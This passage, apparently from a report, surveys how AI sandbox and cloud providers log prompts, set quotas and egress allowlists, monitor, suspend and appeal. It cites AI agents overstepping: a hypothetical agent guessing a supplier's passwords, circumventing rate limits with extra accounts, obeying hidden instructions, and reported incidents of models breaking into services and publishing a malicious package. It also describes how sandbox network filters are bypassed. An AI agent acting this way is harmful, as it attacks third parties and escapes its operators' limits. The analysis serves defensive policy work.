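|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google models | Google models outside the other groups | Prompts, after automated systems detect suspicious activity | 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
| Google Frontier Models | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Automated systems; for customers on the online terms, also people | Master Agreement customers are exempt from human review by default, but not from logging |
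| Advanced AI from other developers | All versions of Claude Mythos and Fable and of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna; newer Claude Opus and Sonnet models when used under Anthropic's verification programme | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Automated tools run by Google and the developer; authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts | Projects for which the developer has approved zero data retention |

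Joining Anthropic's programme therefore changes what Google records. The Advanced AI rules do not apply to a customer who uses Claude Opus 5.5 for ordinary programming, but once that customer turns on verified access for security work, Google logs every prompt and response in that use unless the customer has an exemption. Before a project can use any Advanced AI model, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept an addendum that covers this logging.

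An agent's prompts include the shell's output as well as the employee's request. If the invoicing agent displays a configuration file, any password in it becomes part of the next prompt and could stay in Google's log for 30 days. Customers can't encrypt these logs with their own keys. Harbor Hub generally forbids live production passwords in test environments, and Capy requires customers to keep them in a feature built for secrets. Either precaution would also keep some passwords out of a model developer's logs.

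The exemptions mostly help large customers, because a Master Agreement is a separate contract with Google and small companies normally accept the online terms instead. Google presumably knows its contract customers better and has more to lose by reading their prompts. But an intruder who took over such a customer's account could also benefit, since the exemption depends on the contract and not on who is using the account.

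### Open-weight models and resold access

This monitoring works only if the developer, or a cloud company acting with it, receives the prompts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If the customer runs a copy on a rented machine, the developer receives no prompts and can't suspend access. The model's licence may forbid misuse, but the developer would have to learn of a violation from somebody else. The provider's own policy, the law and any technical limits on the sandbox still apply.

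These models have become good enough for attackers to use. Lawfare described an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. All three models are now old. By July, open-weight models were approaching the overall security capabilities of the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), and underground markets were selling models with their safeguards defeated.

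On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attacks affected several sectors and that attackers increasingly delegated work to machines.

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", agent programs intended for authorised testing. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the wide availability of these frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

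Resold access weakens the developer's rules in a different way from an open model. A reseller forwards other people's requests through its own account with the developer. The developer can still read the prompts, but it doesn't know who sent them, and if it closes the account, the reseller can open another. Since 20 November OpenAI has required companies that give others direct access to its models to get its approval. Criminal resellers have no reason to apply, though an honest sandbox provider that runs a model gateway probably will.

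Developers' reports of misuse are also incomplete. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* argues that the most capable attackers may choose other models for that reason. If so, Anthropic's figures understate those attackers' activity.

Developers' safeguards still have some use despite the NCSC's findings. They hinder people who misuse a mainstream service, while verified researchers get a stronger model and fewer refusals. But the attacks the NCSC described exploited familiar weaknesses, so the attackers didn't need the strongest models, only a cheap one that could keep trying.

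Martin also reports that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. A provider can notice one of its machines sending thousands of login attempts to someone else's system without knowing which model generated the passwords.

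## Limits built into the platform and monitoring for abuse

By the time a provider notices thousands of login attempts from a sandbox, the target server has already received them. Providers therefore also set limits that apply before anyone breaks a rule. They check who is paying, cap how many sandboxes an account can run and for how long, and sometimes restrict which outside addresses a sandbox can reach (egress control).

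Preventing abuse is only one purpose of these limits. In *Resource Limits for Teams and Products*, DigitalOcean says it sets them to manage capacity, reduce risk, and share resources fairly. Its lowest tier allows three virtual machines and no graphics processors. Providers also sell higher limits, so a low cap on a free plan may exist mainly to encourage upgrades.

### Identity and payment checks

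Daytona loosens its limits as customers verify more details and pay more in advance. According to Daytona's *Limits*, a customer with a verified email address can use ten virtual processors across all running sandboxes. Linking a credit card and paying $25 in advance raises the total to 100. An advance of $500 raises it to 250, and $2,000 every 30 days raises it to 500. The advances count toward later usage, and any unused balance carries over, according to Daytona's *How to upgrade your account tier and rate limits*.

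An earlier version of Daytona's tiers also required a connected GitHub account for the second tier, and a verified business email address and phone number for the third. The current version doesn't list those checks. Upgrading is now simpler, but Daytona learns less about who its customers are.

Payment checks mainly stop people who open accounts in bulk. They would deter the miner in the earlier example, whose profit depended on free credit. Someone with a stolen card may still pass the check, and someone who hijacks an account avoids it because the real owner has already passed. The checks also wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents in which models under test attacked real companies, because well-known AI companies and an established partner were running those tests.

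In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to work out which of their customers were foreign, collect those customers' names, addresses and payment details, and verify their identities. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had similar duties. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, a description that fits a hosted shell. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

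The reporting duty relied on a presidential order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks relied on an older order from January 2021. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so American providers still largely decide for themselves how much proof of identity to ask for.

### Caps on number, speed and time

A quota caps how much a customer may use, and a rate limit caps how fast they may use it. The table lists the default limits from E2B's *Billing & limits*, the pricing page for Vercel's sandboxes, and AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

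| Plan | Running at once | Starting new ones | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B Hobby (free) | 20 | 1 a second | 1 hour |
| E2B Pro | 100, or up to 1,100 with add-ons | 5 a second | 24 hours |
| Vercel Hobby (free) | 10 | 20 to 40 virtual processors a minute | 45 minutes |
| Vercel Pro | 10,000 | 150 to 5,000 virtual processors a minute | 24 hours |
| AWS AgentCore Runtime | 5,000 in two US regions, 2,500 elsewhere | 25 a second | 8 hours |

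Vercel's paid plan allows a thousand times as many simultaneous sandboxes as its free plan. E2B charges $150 a month for Pro and $500 a month for each additional 500 sandboxes. It also gives the Pro limits to start-ups whose applications it approves, if they are under three years old and have raised less than $5 million.

Vercel's limit on new sandboxes rises with use. A Pro team that has been idle can start about 75 default-size sandboxes in the first minute, and the limit then climbs to its maximum in roughly ten minutes. This slows a sudden burst from a stolen account more than it slows a business that is already active, but it barely hinders a thief who can wait ten minutes.

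Most published rate limits count requests to the provider's own systems, such as requests to start or list sandboxes, but not the connections that a program inside a sandbox opens to other people's servers. So they protect the provider from overload but do much less to protect the owner of a server that an agent attacks.

Customers who exceed a rate limit normally get an error and a time to wait before retrying. Recent versions of E2B's software wait and retry automatically. An agent that handles the error itself might instead try to get around the limit, for example by registering a second account. Harbor Hub requires customers to stay within their plan's quotas and bans workloads that intentionally circumvent them, so an agent that did this could put its customer in breach.

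Time limits help stop agents that somebody has forgotten about. AgentCore Runtime ends a session after 15 minutes without activity unless the customer changes the setting. AWS's separate Code Interpreter runs for 15 minutes by default and can run for up to eight hours, according to *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*.

Session time limits do little to stop somebody who wants to continue. E2B's limit restarts whenever the customer pauses and resumes a sandbox, and Vercel describes the total lifetime of its persistent sandboxes as "effectively unbounded". An honest customer running a two-hour test on a free plan has to save the test's progress and resume, which is inconvenient but usually possible.

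### Which addresses a sandbox can reach

Most of these companies leave internet access unrestricted by default. E2B's *Internet access*, Modal's *Networking and security* and Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* all describe restrictions as the customer's choice. Cloudflare has a setting to turn internet access off, which implies that it is normally on. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* and AWS's *Resource management* describe exceptions.

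| Platform | Default access | Restrictions or changes available |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | Open | Full block; lists of allowed and denied addresses |
| Modal | Open | Full block; lists of allowed addresses or domain names |
| Vercel | Open | Full block; lists of allowed domains and address ranges |
| Cloudflare | Apparently open | Full block; allowed and denied hosts; customer's own filtering code |
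| Daytona, tiers 1 and 2 | "Essential services" only | None for a single sandbox |
| Daytona, tiers 3 and 4 | Open | Full block; lists of allowed addresses or domain names |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | The ready-made version has the most restrictive settings | Customers can create a version with public internet access |

Daytona's restriction is the strictest that any provider discussed here places on customers who want a general sandbox. It would have stopped the invoicing agent from guessing passwords on the supplier's server, which is not an essential service, but it would also have stopped the agent from fetching a legitimate price list. To let the agent reach one more address, the company would have to pay $500 in advance for the third tier, even if the agent used only a few dollars' worth of computing. That payment also gives the agent access to the rest of the internet by default,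 although it isn't evidence that the agent will behave better.

The long list of essential services includes package registries, code hosts, model developers and cloud storage, as well as Telegram, WhatsApp and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. It also includes domains such as vercel.app and herokuapp.com, where the public can host programs. Somebody on the lowest tier could therefore set up a relay on one of those domains and use it to reach the rest of the internet.

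A filter that checks only the address cannot allow downloads from npm's registry while blocking uploads, because programmers download and publish JavaScript packages at the same address. PyPI uses a separate address for uploads, which Daytona's list of permitted addresses leaves out. That omission might have blocked an upload like Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, whether or not Daytona intended it.

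General clouds also commonly block outgoing port 25, which mail servers use to deliver messages to one another. AWS does this by default on its virtual machines and lifts the block on request. The block stops an agent from running its own spam server, but not from sending spam through a mail company's website or a messaging service. Most honest customers already send their invoices through a mail company and will barely notice the block, but those who run their own mail server have to ask for an exception.

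Programs can get around some filters based on domain names. Encrypted web connections usually reveal the hostname at the start, and Modal and Vercel check this name without decrypting the rest. A program can give a permitted hostname and then, inside the encrypted connection, request another site on the same shared infrastructure. Vercel says that many hosting companies reject such requests but that its own firewall doesn't prevent them by default.

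When a customer sets a list of domains, Daytona decrypts the traffic, checks the hostname of each request, and encrypts the traffic again with its own certificate. This closes much of the gap, but programs that accept only certain certificates stop working until the customer adds Daytona's.

E2B's filter has to accept a connection before it can decide whether the destination is allowed, so a blocked connection can look successful from inside the sandbox. A port scanner running there might report open ports on machines that never received its traffic. Anyone investigating an apparent attack from a restricted E2B sandbox should look for an actual reply from the target.

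### A smaller quota compared with an allowlist

Suppose an account runs 100 sandboxes and a program in each opens ten connections a second, for a total of 3.6 million an hour. If the provider cuts the quota to ten sandboxes, the total falls to 360,000 an hour. The program can still connect to anyone, but it needs ten hours to make as many connections as it used to make in one.

A quota of ten sandboxes per account helps a server that can handle 100 requests a second but not 1,000. It doesn't prevent the password guessing in the earlier cases, because one sandbox can try 300 passwords in 30 seconds. A customer can also get back to 1,000 requests a second by opening 100 connections a second from each of the ten sandboxes, or by registering nine more accounts. Because each account has its own quota, the limit works much better with identity checks.

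The smaller quota slows down honest users. If the invoicing company has 100 tests that each take ten minutes, it can finish them in ten minutes with 100 sandboxes but needs 100 minutes with ten.

An allowlist, which permits connections only to listed addresses, leaves the total at 3.6 million requests but limits which servers can receive them. If the supplier's server is not on the list, it receives none, however many sandboxes the customer starts, provided that no listed service relays the traffic. But if the server is listed because the agent needs its prices, it can still receive all 3.6 million. The company would then need both controls, and preferably a limit on requests in its own agent program.

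Vercel's free plan also limits total monthly use. Ten sandboxes of the default size would exhaust its memory allowance in ten and a half hours, after about 3.8 million connections. They would stop sooner if they used up the plan's five hours of processor time. Those five hours would earn a miner half a cent at the mining example's rate of a tenth of a cent an hour.

### Tools that customers have to switch on

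Vercel now offers its full egress firewall on free accounts, according to *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*, so cost is no longer a reason to leave a Vercel sandbox's outbound traffic unrestricted. The customer still has to know which addresses the agent needs. Vercel enforces the firewall rules on the host machine, outside the sandbox, and says in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that code inside cannot change or bypass them.

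Modal, Vercel and E2B also let customers change the network rules while a sandbox is running. The invoicing company could allow open access while its agent installs the new date library, then restrict the sandbox to the few addresses the agent still needs. If the library's documentation contained hidden instructions to attack the supplier, the agent might try to obey them, but its connections would fail. This defence works only if the agent no longer needs the supplier's server.

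Passwords can stay outside the sandbox too. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the password to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. E2B and Vercel offer similar features. The agent can use the supplier's price service without seeing the password, so it can't leak the password or copy it into a model developer's logs, but it can still misuse the access the password gives.

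Customers can write finer rules in code. An example in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* rejects every web request except the kind normally used to fetch a page or file. If encrypted traffic is also inspected, such a rule would let an agent download an npm package but not publish one. It would also stop the agent from using any legitimate service that requires it to submit data.

AgentCore Policy checks an agent's requests to use tools, such as a function that issues refunds. AWS made it generally available on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The check runs in AWS's Gateway, a service between the agent and its remote tools, so neither the model nor the agent's code controls whether a request passes. AWS argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that customers should treat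 the model as untrusted because hidden text can hijack it and it can make confident mistakes.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the Gateway to run a tool, for example to refund $300.
2. The Gateway compares the user, the tool and the amount with rules written in Cedar, a language for permissions.
3. If any rule forbids the request, or no rule permits it, the Gateway refuses.
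4. Otherwise the tool runs.

AWS also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always forbid. Customers can describe a rule in ordinary English and have AWS translate it into Cedar. Automated checks then look for mistakes, such as conditions that no request could meet. For testing, customers can use a log-only mode that records decisions without enforcing them, but the rules will block nothing if the customer forgets to turn enforcement on.

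Cedar evaluates each request separately and returns the same decision for identical requests, so a rule that permits refunds under $500 would not by itself stop an agent from issuing a hundred refunds of $499. The policy also covers only tool requests sent through the Gateway, which is the larger gap for an agent with a shell. If the agent's sandbox has open internet access, a shell command can contact the supplier directly without going through the Gateway. The company would also have to restrict the sandbox's network access.

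### What a provider can observe

Providers already measure much of what happens on their machines because they bill for it. Vercel charges for active processor time, memory and data sent. In its sample bills, Vercel assumes that an agent's sandbox uses its processors 10% of the time, because the agent spends the rest waiting for the model. A cryptocurrency miner that uses nearly 100% is therefore easy to notice.

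OneClickClaw says it collects data about shell sessions, network activity and files, and records which ports are waiting for connections, on servers where the customer has enabled remote shell access. Its acceptable-use policy prohibits disabling or evading this monitoring.

Each kind of evidence can also have an innocent explanation.

| What the provider observes | Possible abuse | Possible innocent cause |
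|---|---|---|
| Processors near 100% for days | Cryptocurrency mining | A long scientific calculation |
| Thousands of short connections to one server | Password guessing | Price checks from many sandboxes |
| Connections to many ports on one machine | Preparation for a break-in | A test that the owner ordered |
| A new port open to the internet | A relay for other people's traffic | A preview of an unfinished website |
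| A complaint from outside | An attack | A mistake about the address or the time |

The password guesses and the price checks can look nearly identical in traffic records. Both are short encrypted connections to the same supplier, and unless the provider decrypts them, it sees the hostname, the times and the amount of data, but not the passwords. The supplier can see hundreds of failed logins in its own records, so its complaint may be the provider's first clear evidence.

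Shell records seldom show whether a person or an agent chose a command, because both can use the same key and enter the same text. Fast or overnight activity may suggest an agent, but ordinary scripts are also fast and can run at night.

Some of these blind spots are a matter of choice, since whoever controls the host machine can often inspect a sandbox's disk or memory. In one of Modal's two kinds of sandbox, a program called gVisor handles requests that code would normally make to the host's operating system. Modal uses gVisor to isolate customers from one another, but software in that position could also record what the code does. Even a full record, however, would not show whether the supplier had agreed to a test.

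Automated monitoring works best when the provider contacts the customer before acting, because an automatic shutdown could destroy days of work in a week-long calculation. Deno says it will notify customers whose usage differs significantly from the norm and, where possible, contact them before dealing with an unreasonable burden. Harbor Hub promises reasonable efforts to notify customers when it slows or stops a runaway job.

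### The privacy objection

Customers may reasonably object that monitoring covers everyone in order to catch a few. Records of connections and files can reveal a lot even if the provider never reads the contents. If a law firm's agent contacts a bankruptcy court every morning and creates folders named after clients, the provider could learn who is in financial trouble. Those clients never accepted the provider's terms and may not know the provider exists.

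Decryption makes the objection stronger. When Daytona enforces a list of domains, its proxy has to handle the unencrypted request, which may contain personal data or a password. A customer who restricts domains to protect that data must therefore trust Daytona with it.

Providers can argue that they need some records to bill correctly, keep shared machines working and answer complaints. They also limit what they inspect. Modal says it never decrypts traffic to enforce its domain lists, and Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains where the customer has set rules that require it. At OneClickClaw, remote shell access is off by default, and the policy describes the monitoring that comes with it.

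The reply is convincing for processor use and traffic volume, which reveal little about individuals but expose many common abuses. It is weaker for file names and hostnames, especially if the provider keeps them long after the bill is paid.

Customers can keep the more detailed records themselves. E2B, Daytona and Vercel let customers send web traffic through a proxy they control, which can log each request. If the supplier complained, the invoicing company could check that log and show the provider only the relevant entries. A customer who intruded deliberately could delete the log or hand over a false one, so the provider would still need its own traffic records.

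## Suspension, termination and reports to authorities

The supplier whose server received several hundred password guesses can look up which company operates the internet address they came from and send that company an abuse report, a complaint that one of its addresses or accounts is causing harm. The supplier can do this without knowing that an agent made the guesses. An automated alert inside the provider can open the same case.

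A full case has six steps, although providers reserve the right to skip most of them:

1. The provider matches the address and time to a sandbox and an account, then compares the complaint with its own traffic records.
2. If the activity is still going on, the provider slows or stops the sandbox.
3. The provider tells the customer what it found and asks for an explanation or a repair.
4. If no repair follows, or the danger extends beyond one sandbox, the provider suspends the account, which stops access for a time.
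5. The provider restores access or terminates the account or contract, which ends it.
6. The customer appeals against the suspension or termination, if the provider offers a way to do so.

Finding the responsible account depends heavily on how detailed the complaint is. Several customers may use the same IP address within an hour, so a report without an exact time and time zone can lead to the wrong account. Tenki asks people who report abuse for enough detail to identify and investigate the problem.

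The complaint may also reach a different company first. If a sandbox specialist runs on Google Cloud, a public lookup of the address will probably name Google. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* requires customers whose main business is hosting other people's content or services to publish their own rules, keep a public channel for complaints and a monitored one for Google, and deal with complaints promptly. So Google could pass the supplier's complaint to the sandbox company, which would pass it to the invoicing company. The agent may keep guessing passwords while the complaint is passed along. A sandbox company that ignores Google's messages risks being suspended itself.

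### How much warning customers get

Harbor Hub promises to give customers notice and a chance to fix a violation before it suspends them, but only "where practicable". Notice is hardly practicable while an agent is attacking somebody, so Harbor Hub would probably stop the agent first and notify the customer afterwards. In its Terms of Service, Harbor Hub also promises to limit a suspension to what is reasonably necessary and to restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the cause. Most of the other providers discussed here don't make these two promises.

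Tenki reserves more discretion. If it reasonably determines that a customer broke its policy, it may take any action it considers appropriate, from quarantining one workload to ending all access. It may act at once without notice in severe cases, which include attacks on third parties and so would include the password guessing.

Isorun's policy provides for a warning, suspension during the investigation, and termination for severe or repeated violations. For cryptocurrency mining and denial-of-service attacks, Isorun terminates immediately, without a warning or suspension first. This is harsh on a customer whose agent installed a date library with a hidden miner, since that customer is also a victim. Vercel needs only a reasonable belief that a customer is violating its policy to restrict, suspend or terminate access. It gives notice, but can act at the same time.

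Akamai (2026), which delivers web content and rents out cloud machines, may block or delete content immediately and notifies the customer in advance "where appropriate". A single material violation can be enough for termination. But in deciding whether a violation occurred, Akamai may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply, including its processes for preventing and removing forbidden activity. AWS's acceptable-use policy contains almost the same sentence.

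Unlike most attribution clauses, that sentence lets customers point to the care they took. The invoicing company could show that it restricted its agent's network access, kept logs and stopped the agent at the first alert. But neither Akamai nor AWS has to give this evidence any weight, and the sentence doesn't reduce what the customer may owe others.

On its platform for AI models and agents, Google Cloud may first ask the customer to clarify a flagged prompt. If the customer doesn't address the behaviour, or if the abuse is severe or recurring, Google may suspend or terminate access to the platform or to Google Cloud services more broadly. A company could therefore lose access to its virtual machines because of prompts its agent sent to a model.

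| Provider | Warning before action | When it may act at once | Money and data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor Hub | "Where practicable", with a chance to cure | When notice isn't practicable | Fees generally non-refundable; content deleted within 90 days of termination |
| Tenki | None promised | Severe violations | No refund |
| Isorun | First step on its list | Mining and denial-of-service attacks | Not covered in its AUP |
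| Vercel | Notice, but no waiting period | Any violation it reasonably believes is happening | Not covered in its AUP |
| Akamai | "Where appropriate" | Any violation | It may delete the offending content |
| AWS | Two business days for prohibited content | Security risks, among other grounds | Fees can continue during suspension |
| Google Cloud | Usually an email with time to fix the problem | Emergency security issues | No access to data until an appeal succeeds |

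### AWS's deadlines

The AWS Service Terms define "Prohibited Content" as content that breaks the law, infringes somebody's rights or violates a material term of the contract, including the acceptable-use policy. AWS notifies the customer of such content and may ask for its removal. If the customer hasn't removed or blocked it within two business days, AWS may do so itself. AWS may suspend services under this procedure only to the extent that it can't remove or block the content.

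AWS can remove content without prior notice if the content is illegal, if it may disrupt or threaten AWS's services, or if the law or an official order requires removal. It promises prompt notice afterwards, unless the law forbids it. AWS terminates the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

AWS's two-business-day procedure suits a forbidden file on a web server much better than an attack in progress. If AWS sent its notice at noon on a Friday, the customer would have until about noon on Tuesday, and an agent that tried ten passwords a second would make nearly 3.5 million attempts by then. AWS wouldn't have to wait, however, because the AWS Customer Agreement lets it suspend access "immediately upon notice" when it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party.

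A suspended AWS customer still owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period and gets no service credits for the downtime. AWS may choose not to bill for the time after it suspends an account, unless it later reinstates the account. A customer who proves that the suspension was a mistake may therefore be billed for days when the account was unusable.

AWS can terminate the contract if the customer doesn't remedy a material breach within 30 days of notice. It can also terminate immediately if the problem that led to a suspension can't be remedied or the customer hasn't remedied it within 30 days. It is unclear how these terms apply to an attack that has already ended. The invoicing company can stop the agent, change its permissions and apologise to the supplier, but it can't undo the guesses. AWS would probably treat better controls as a remedy for a first incident, although the agreement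 doesn't require it to.

Customers may also lose access to their data when a contract ends. AWS normally leaves a customer's content in place for 30 days afterwards and lets customers who have paid retrieve it, but it doesn't promise this after a termination for cause. Harbor Hub lets customers export their content during the contract but promises no export period afterwards. Customers of either company therefore need to keep a copy elsewhere.

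### One misbehaving agent among forty

Suppose the invoicing company now runs 40 agents, each in its own sandbox, and one of them is guessing the supplier's password. The provider can end the attack by stopping that sandbox, which leaves the other 39 agents working. Suspending the account would stop all 40, including the one that sends out the month's invoices.

Stopping one sandbox is enough if the trouble came from that agent's task, such as getting a price list from a locked server, but not if all 40 agents installed the same library with hidden instructions or a thief has the account's key and can start more sandboxes. The provider can check whether the other sandboxes are contacting the supplier and whether new ones keep replacing the stopped one. It shouldn't assume that replacements mean the customer is defying it, because many agent programs restart a failed sandbox automatically.

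Under its terms, Harbor Hub can terminate a single run or suspend part of the service. Google Cloud suspends at several levels, which its guidelines on project suspension describe.

| What Google suspends | Typical reason | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A violation that the owner didn't fix | All workloads in that project |
| A user's Google Cloud access | Consistent violations through the user's projects | The user's access to all of their Cloud projects |
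| A billing account | Violations, missed payments or suspected fraud | Every resource attached to the billing account |
| A user's whole Google account | Violations of Google's wider terms, or a legal requirement | The user's access to all Google products |

The company can limit the damage in advance by putting groups of agents into separate projects with separate passwords. Google could then suspend the project that contains the faulty agent without interrupting the invoices. But if the projects share one billing account, suspected fraud would stop all of them. Google also recommends at least two owners for each project, because it suspends a project when it suspends the project's only owner.

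### What a mistaken suspension can cost

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, a hosting company. Railway had more than three million users and hosted about ten million services and databases, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google suspended the account incorrectly through an automated action that affected many accounts, and contacted no customers individually beforehand.

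Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC. Its staff identified the cause nine minutes later, filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and regained access to the account at 22:29. The outage still lasted about eight hours, because the machines were off, the disks were inaccessible and the network was down, and each had to be recovered separately. The last disks came back at 23:54, and Railway's network began carrying customers' traffic again at 01:38.

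The suspension also disabled services that didn't run on Google Cloud. Railway kept other workloads on AWS and on its own hardware, but its network relied on a system at Google to find them. Once the stored routes expired, visitors couldn't reach those workloads. During the recovery, a burst of repeated requests from Railway led GitHub to rate-limit it, which blocked some logins and builds.

Railway accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one company and planned to keep Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic. Google hadn't explained the suspension publicly when InfoQ (2026) covered it. InfoQ also quoted a Railway customer who had made an emergency move to Azure. TechRadar mentioned suspicious activity, but without an explanation from Google, outsiders can't tell whether real activity was misinterpreted or there was none. Khanduri and De Arkland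 don't connect the suspension with an AI agent. The suspension is still relevant because a sandbox company that rents its machines from a larger cloud provider could fail in the same way, which would stop every customer's agents.

Google had faced the same complaint in 2018, when it nearly deleted the account of a customer that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar panels across eight countries. Tech Monitor reported that Google apologised and promised to give customers with an established payment history advance notice and five days to respond to suspicious activity. Google also promised to stop automatically suspending established customers with offline payment arrangements. Railway did not get five days to respond, and it is unclear whether Google's promises still applied in 2026.

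Despite mistakes like this, providers should sometimes act before checking an alert. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the harm to the victim if the provider waits an hour to check, and *M* the harm to an honest customer if the provider acts wrongly. Acting at once is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*.

If closing the whole account by mistake would do 20 times as much harm as an hour's wait, the provider should be more than 95% sure before it acts. If stopping one sandbox by mistake would do only half as much harm as the wait, being 34% sure is enough. These numbers are invented, and no provider can measure *H* and *M* this precisely. But the comparison explains why a provider can reasonably stop a single sandbox on weak evidence but should call the customer before closing the account. Suspension is also safer than deletion, because a provider can't reverse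 a deletion if the customer turns out to be innocent.

### Appeals

Google Cloud describes its appeal process in the most detail. The project's owner opens the appeal page from the warning email or the console, explains what the project does and lists the steps taken to fix the problem. Google usually answers within two business days. It says its algorithms flag legitimate behaviour as malicious only "in extremely rare instances", and that customers can then appeal with a business justification. A security firm testing a client's server would include its signed permission in this appeal.

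Two business days without its agents would hurt the invoicing company, which also can't download its data until the appeal succeeds. Railway regained access seven minutes after filing its ticket, but it also contacted its Google account manager directly. Missing the warning, which Google emails to the project owner, is worse because Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension.

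Harbor Hub, Tenki, Isorun, Vercel and Akamai don't describe an appeal process in their acceptable-use policies. Customers can write to the contact address to contest a decision, and the provider can reverse it. But they have no deadline for an answer and no assurance that a different person will review the case. An agent's logs could help the customer's case, especially if they show a hidden instruction and when the company intervened.

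### Who reports to whom

Abuse reports come from outsiders, who usually have no contract with the provider and can't force it to act. Isorun, Vercel and Akamai publish an address or form for these reports, while Tenki uses its general contact address. Harbor Hub gives one legal address for questions and reports of flaws, but its policy doesn't mention complaints from outsiders. A provider should check abuse reports before acting on them, since a competitor could send a false one.

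Customers' reports mainly concern the provider's own security. Tenki asks for a reasonable opportunity to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Harbor Hub and Tenki also require customers to report suspected unauthorised access promptly. That covers a stolen key and may cover an agent hijacked by hidden text, but neither company explicitly requires customers to report an agent that overreached. The invoicing company would be wise to report such an incident anyway, because the provider may otherwise hear of the attack from the supplier first.

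Most reporting to the authorities is voluntary under providers' own policies. Harbor Hub may report unlawful activity where required or appropriate, Isorun may report illegal activities, and Tenki may disclose information to protect people's rights, property or safety. Tenki says without qualification that it will report child sexual abuse material.

### Reports and explanations that the law requires

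Some duties apply whatever the contract provides. The main ones in American and EU law for a company that hosts customers' data are these:

| Rule | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A, United States | The provider has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material or certain related crimes | Report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible |
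| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | At all times | Offer an easy way to report illegal content, and tell the sender what it decided |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The provider restricts content or an account as illegal or against its terms | Give the customer clear and specific reasons |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | The provider suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly inform the police or judicial authorities |

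The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline. Congress extended providers' reporting duty in May 2024 to cover child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. It also raised the maximum fines for providers that knowingly and wilfully fail to report. A provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users now faces up to $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for a later one. For larger providers, the maximums are $850,000 and $1 million.

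The American law doesn't require providers to search for this material. An agent that collects images from the web might download some of it into a sandbox that is deleted an hour later, and the provider might never know. Once a provider reports the material, it must preserve the contents of the report for a year, up from 90 days before 2024. Harbor Hub promises to delete content within 90 days of termination, except for data that the law requires it to keep.

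The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies outside the EU that direct their services to its member states (Keller and Barata, *Digital Services Act (DSA)*), and regulators can fine them up to 6% of annual revenue. Articles 16 to 18 apply to hosting services in general, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor, according to the list of articles published by EMR (2022), a German media law institute. A sandbox company that stores customers' files at their request probably counts as a hosting service.

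Article 16 requires providers to let any person or organisation report illegal content through a mechanism that is easy to access and use, according to the European Parliament's summary. The provider must then tell the sender what it decided and did, and Article 17 requires it to give the affected customer its reasons and their legal basis, according to Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. Both articles concern information that customers store or publish, so they apply more clearly to a web page that distributes malware than to a burst of login attempts, which leaves little content on the provider's machine. The Act also requires online platforms such as social networks, but not ordinary hosting providers, to run an internal complaints system. A European customer may therefore have a right to know why the provider closed its account but no right to an internal appeal.

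Article 18 has a lower threshold than the American law, because a suspicion is enough, and it covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones. It has applied to hosting services of every size since 17 February 2024, according to the *FAQs* of the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police. The Act gives human trafficking, terrorism and the sexual abuse of children as examples of the offences, but doesn't include a full list. A provider that has already reported material to the CyberTipline can give the BKA the American report number instead of entering everything again.

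Guessing a supplier's password to get a price list wouldn't normally threaten anyone's life. If the agent had broken into the system that controls a hospital's ventilators, the provider would have to consider Article 18 at once, even if the break-in was an accident. Cases between these two are harder, and providers must judge them individually. The European Commission has asked hosting companies, police forces and courts how they apply the article, according to *EC consultation on the application of Article 18 of the DSA*, an announcement by Poland's communications regulator, UKE.

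Neither Article 18 nor the American law would require a provider to report the password guessing to the police. Other laws might, for example if the agent had exposed personal data.

### Counting suspensions

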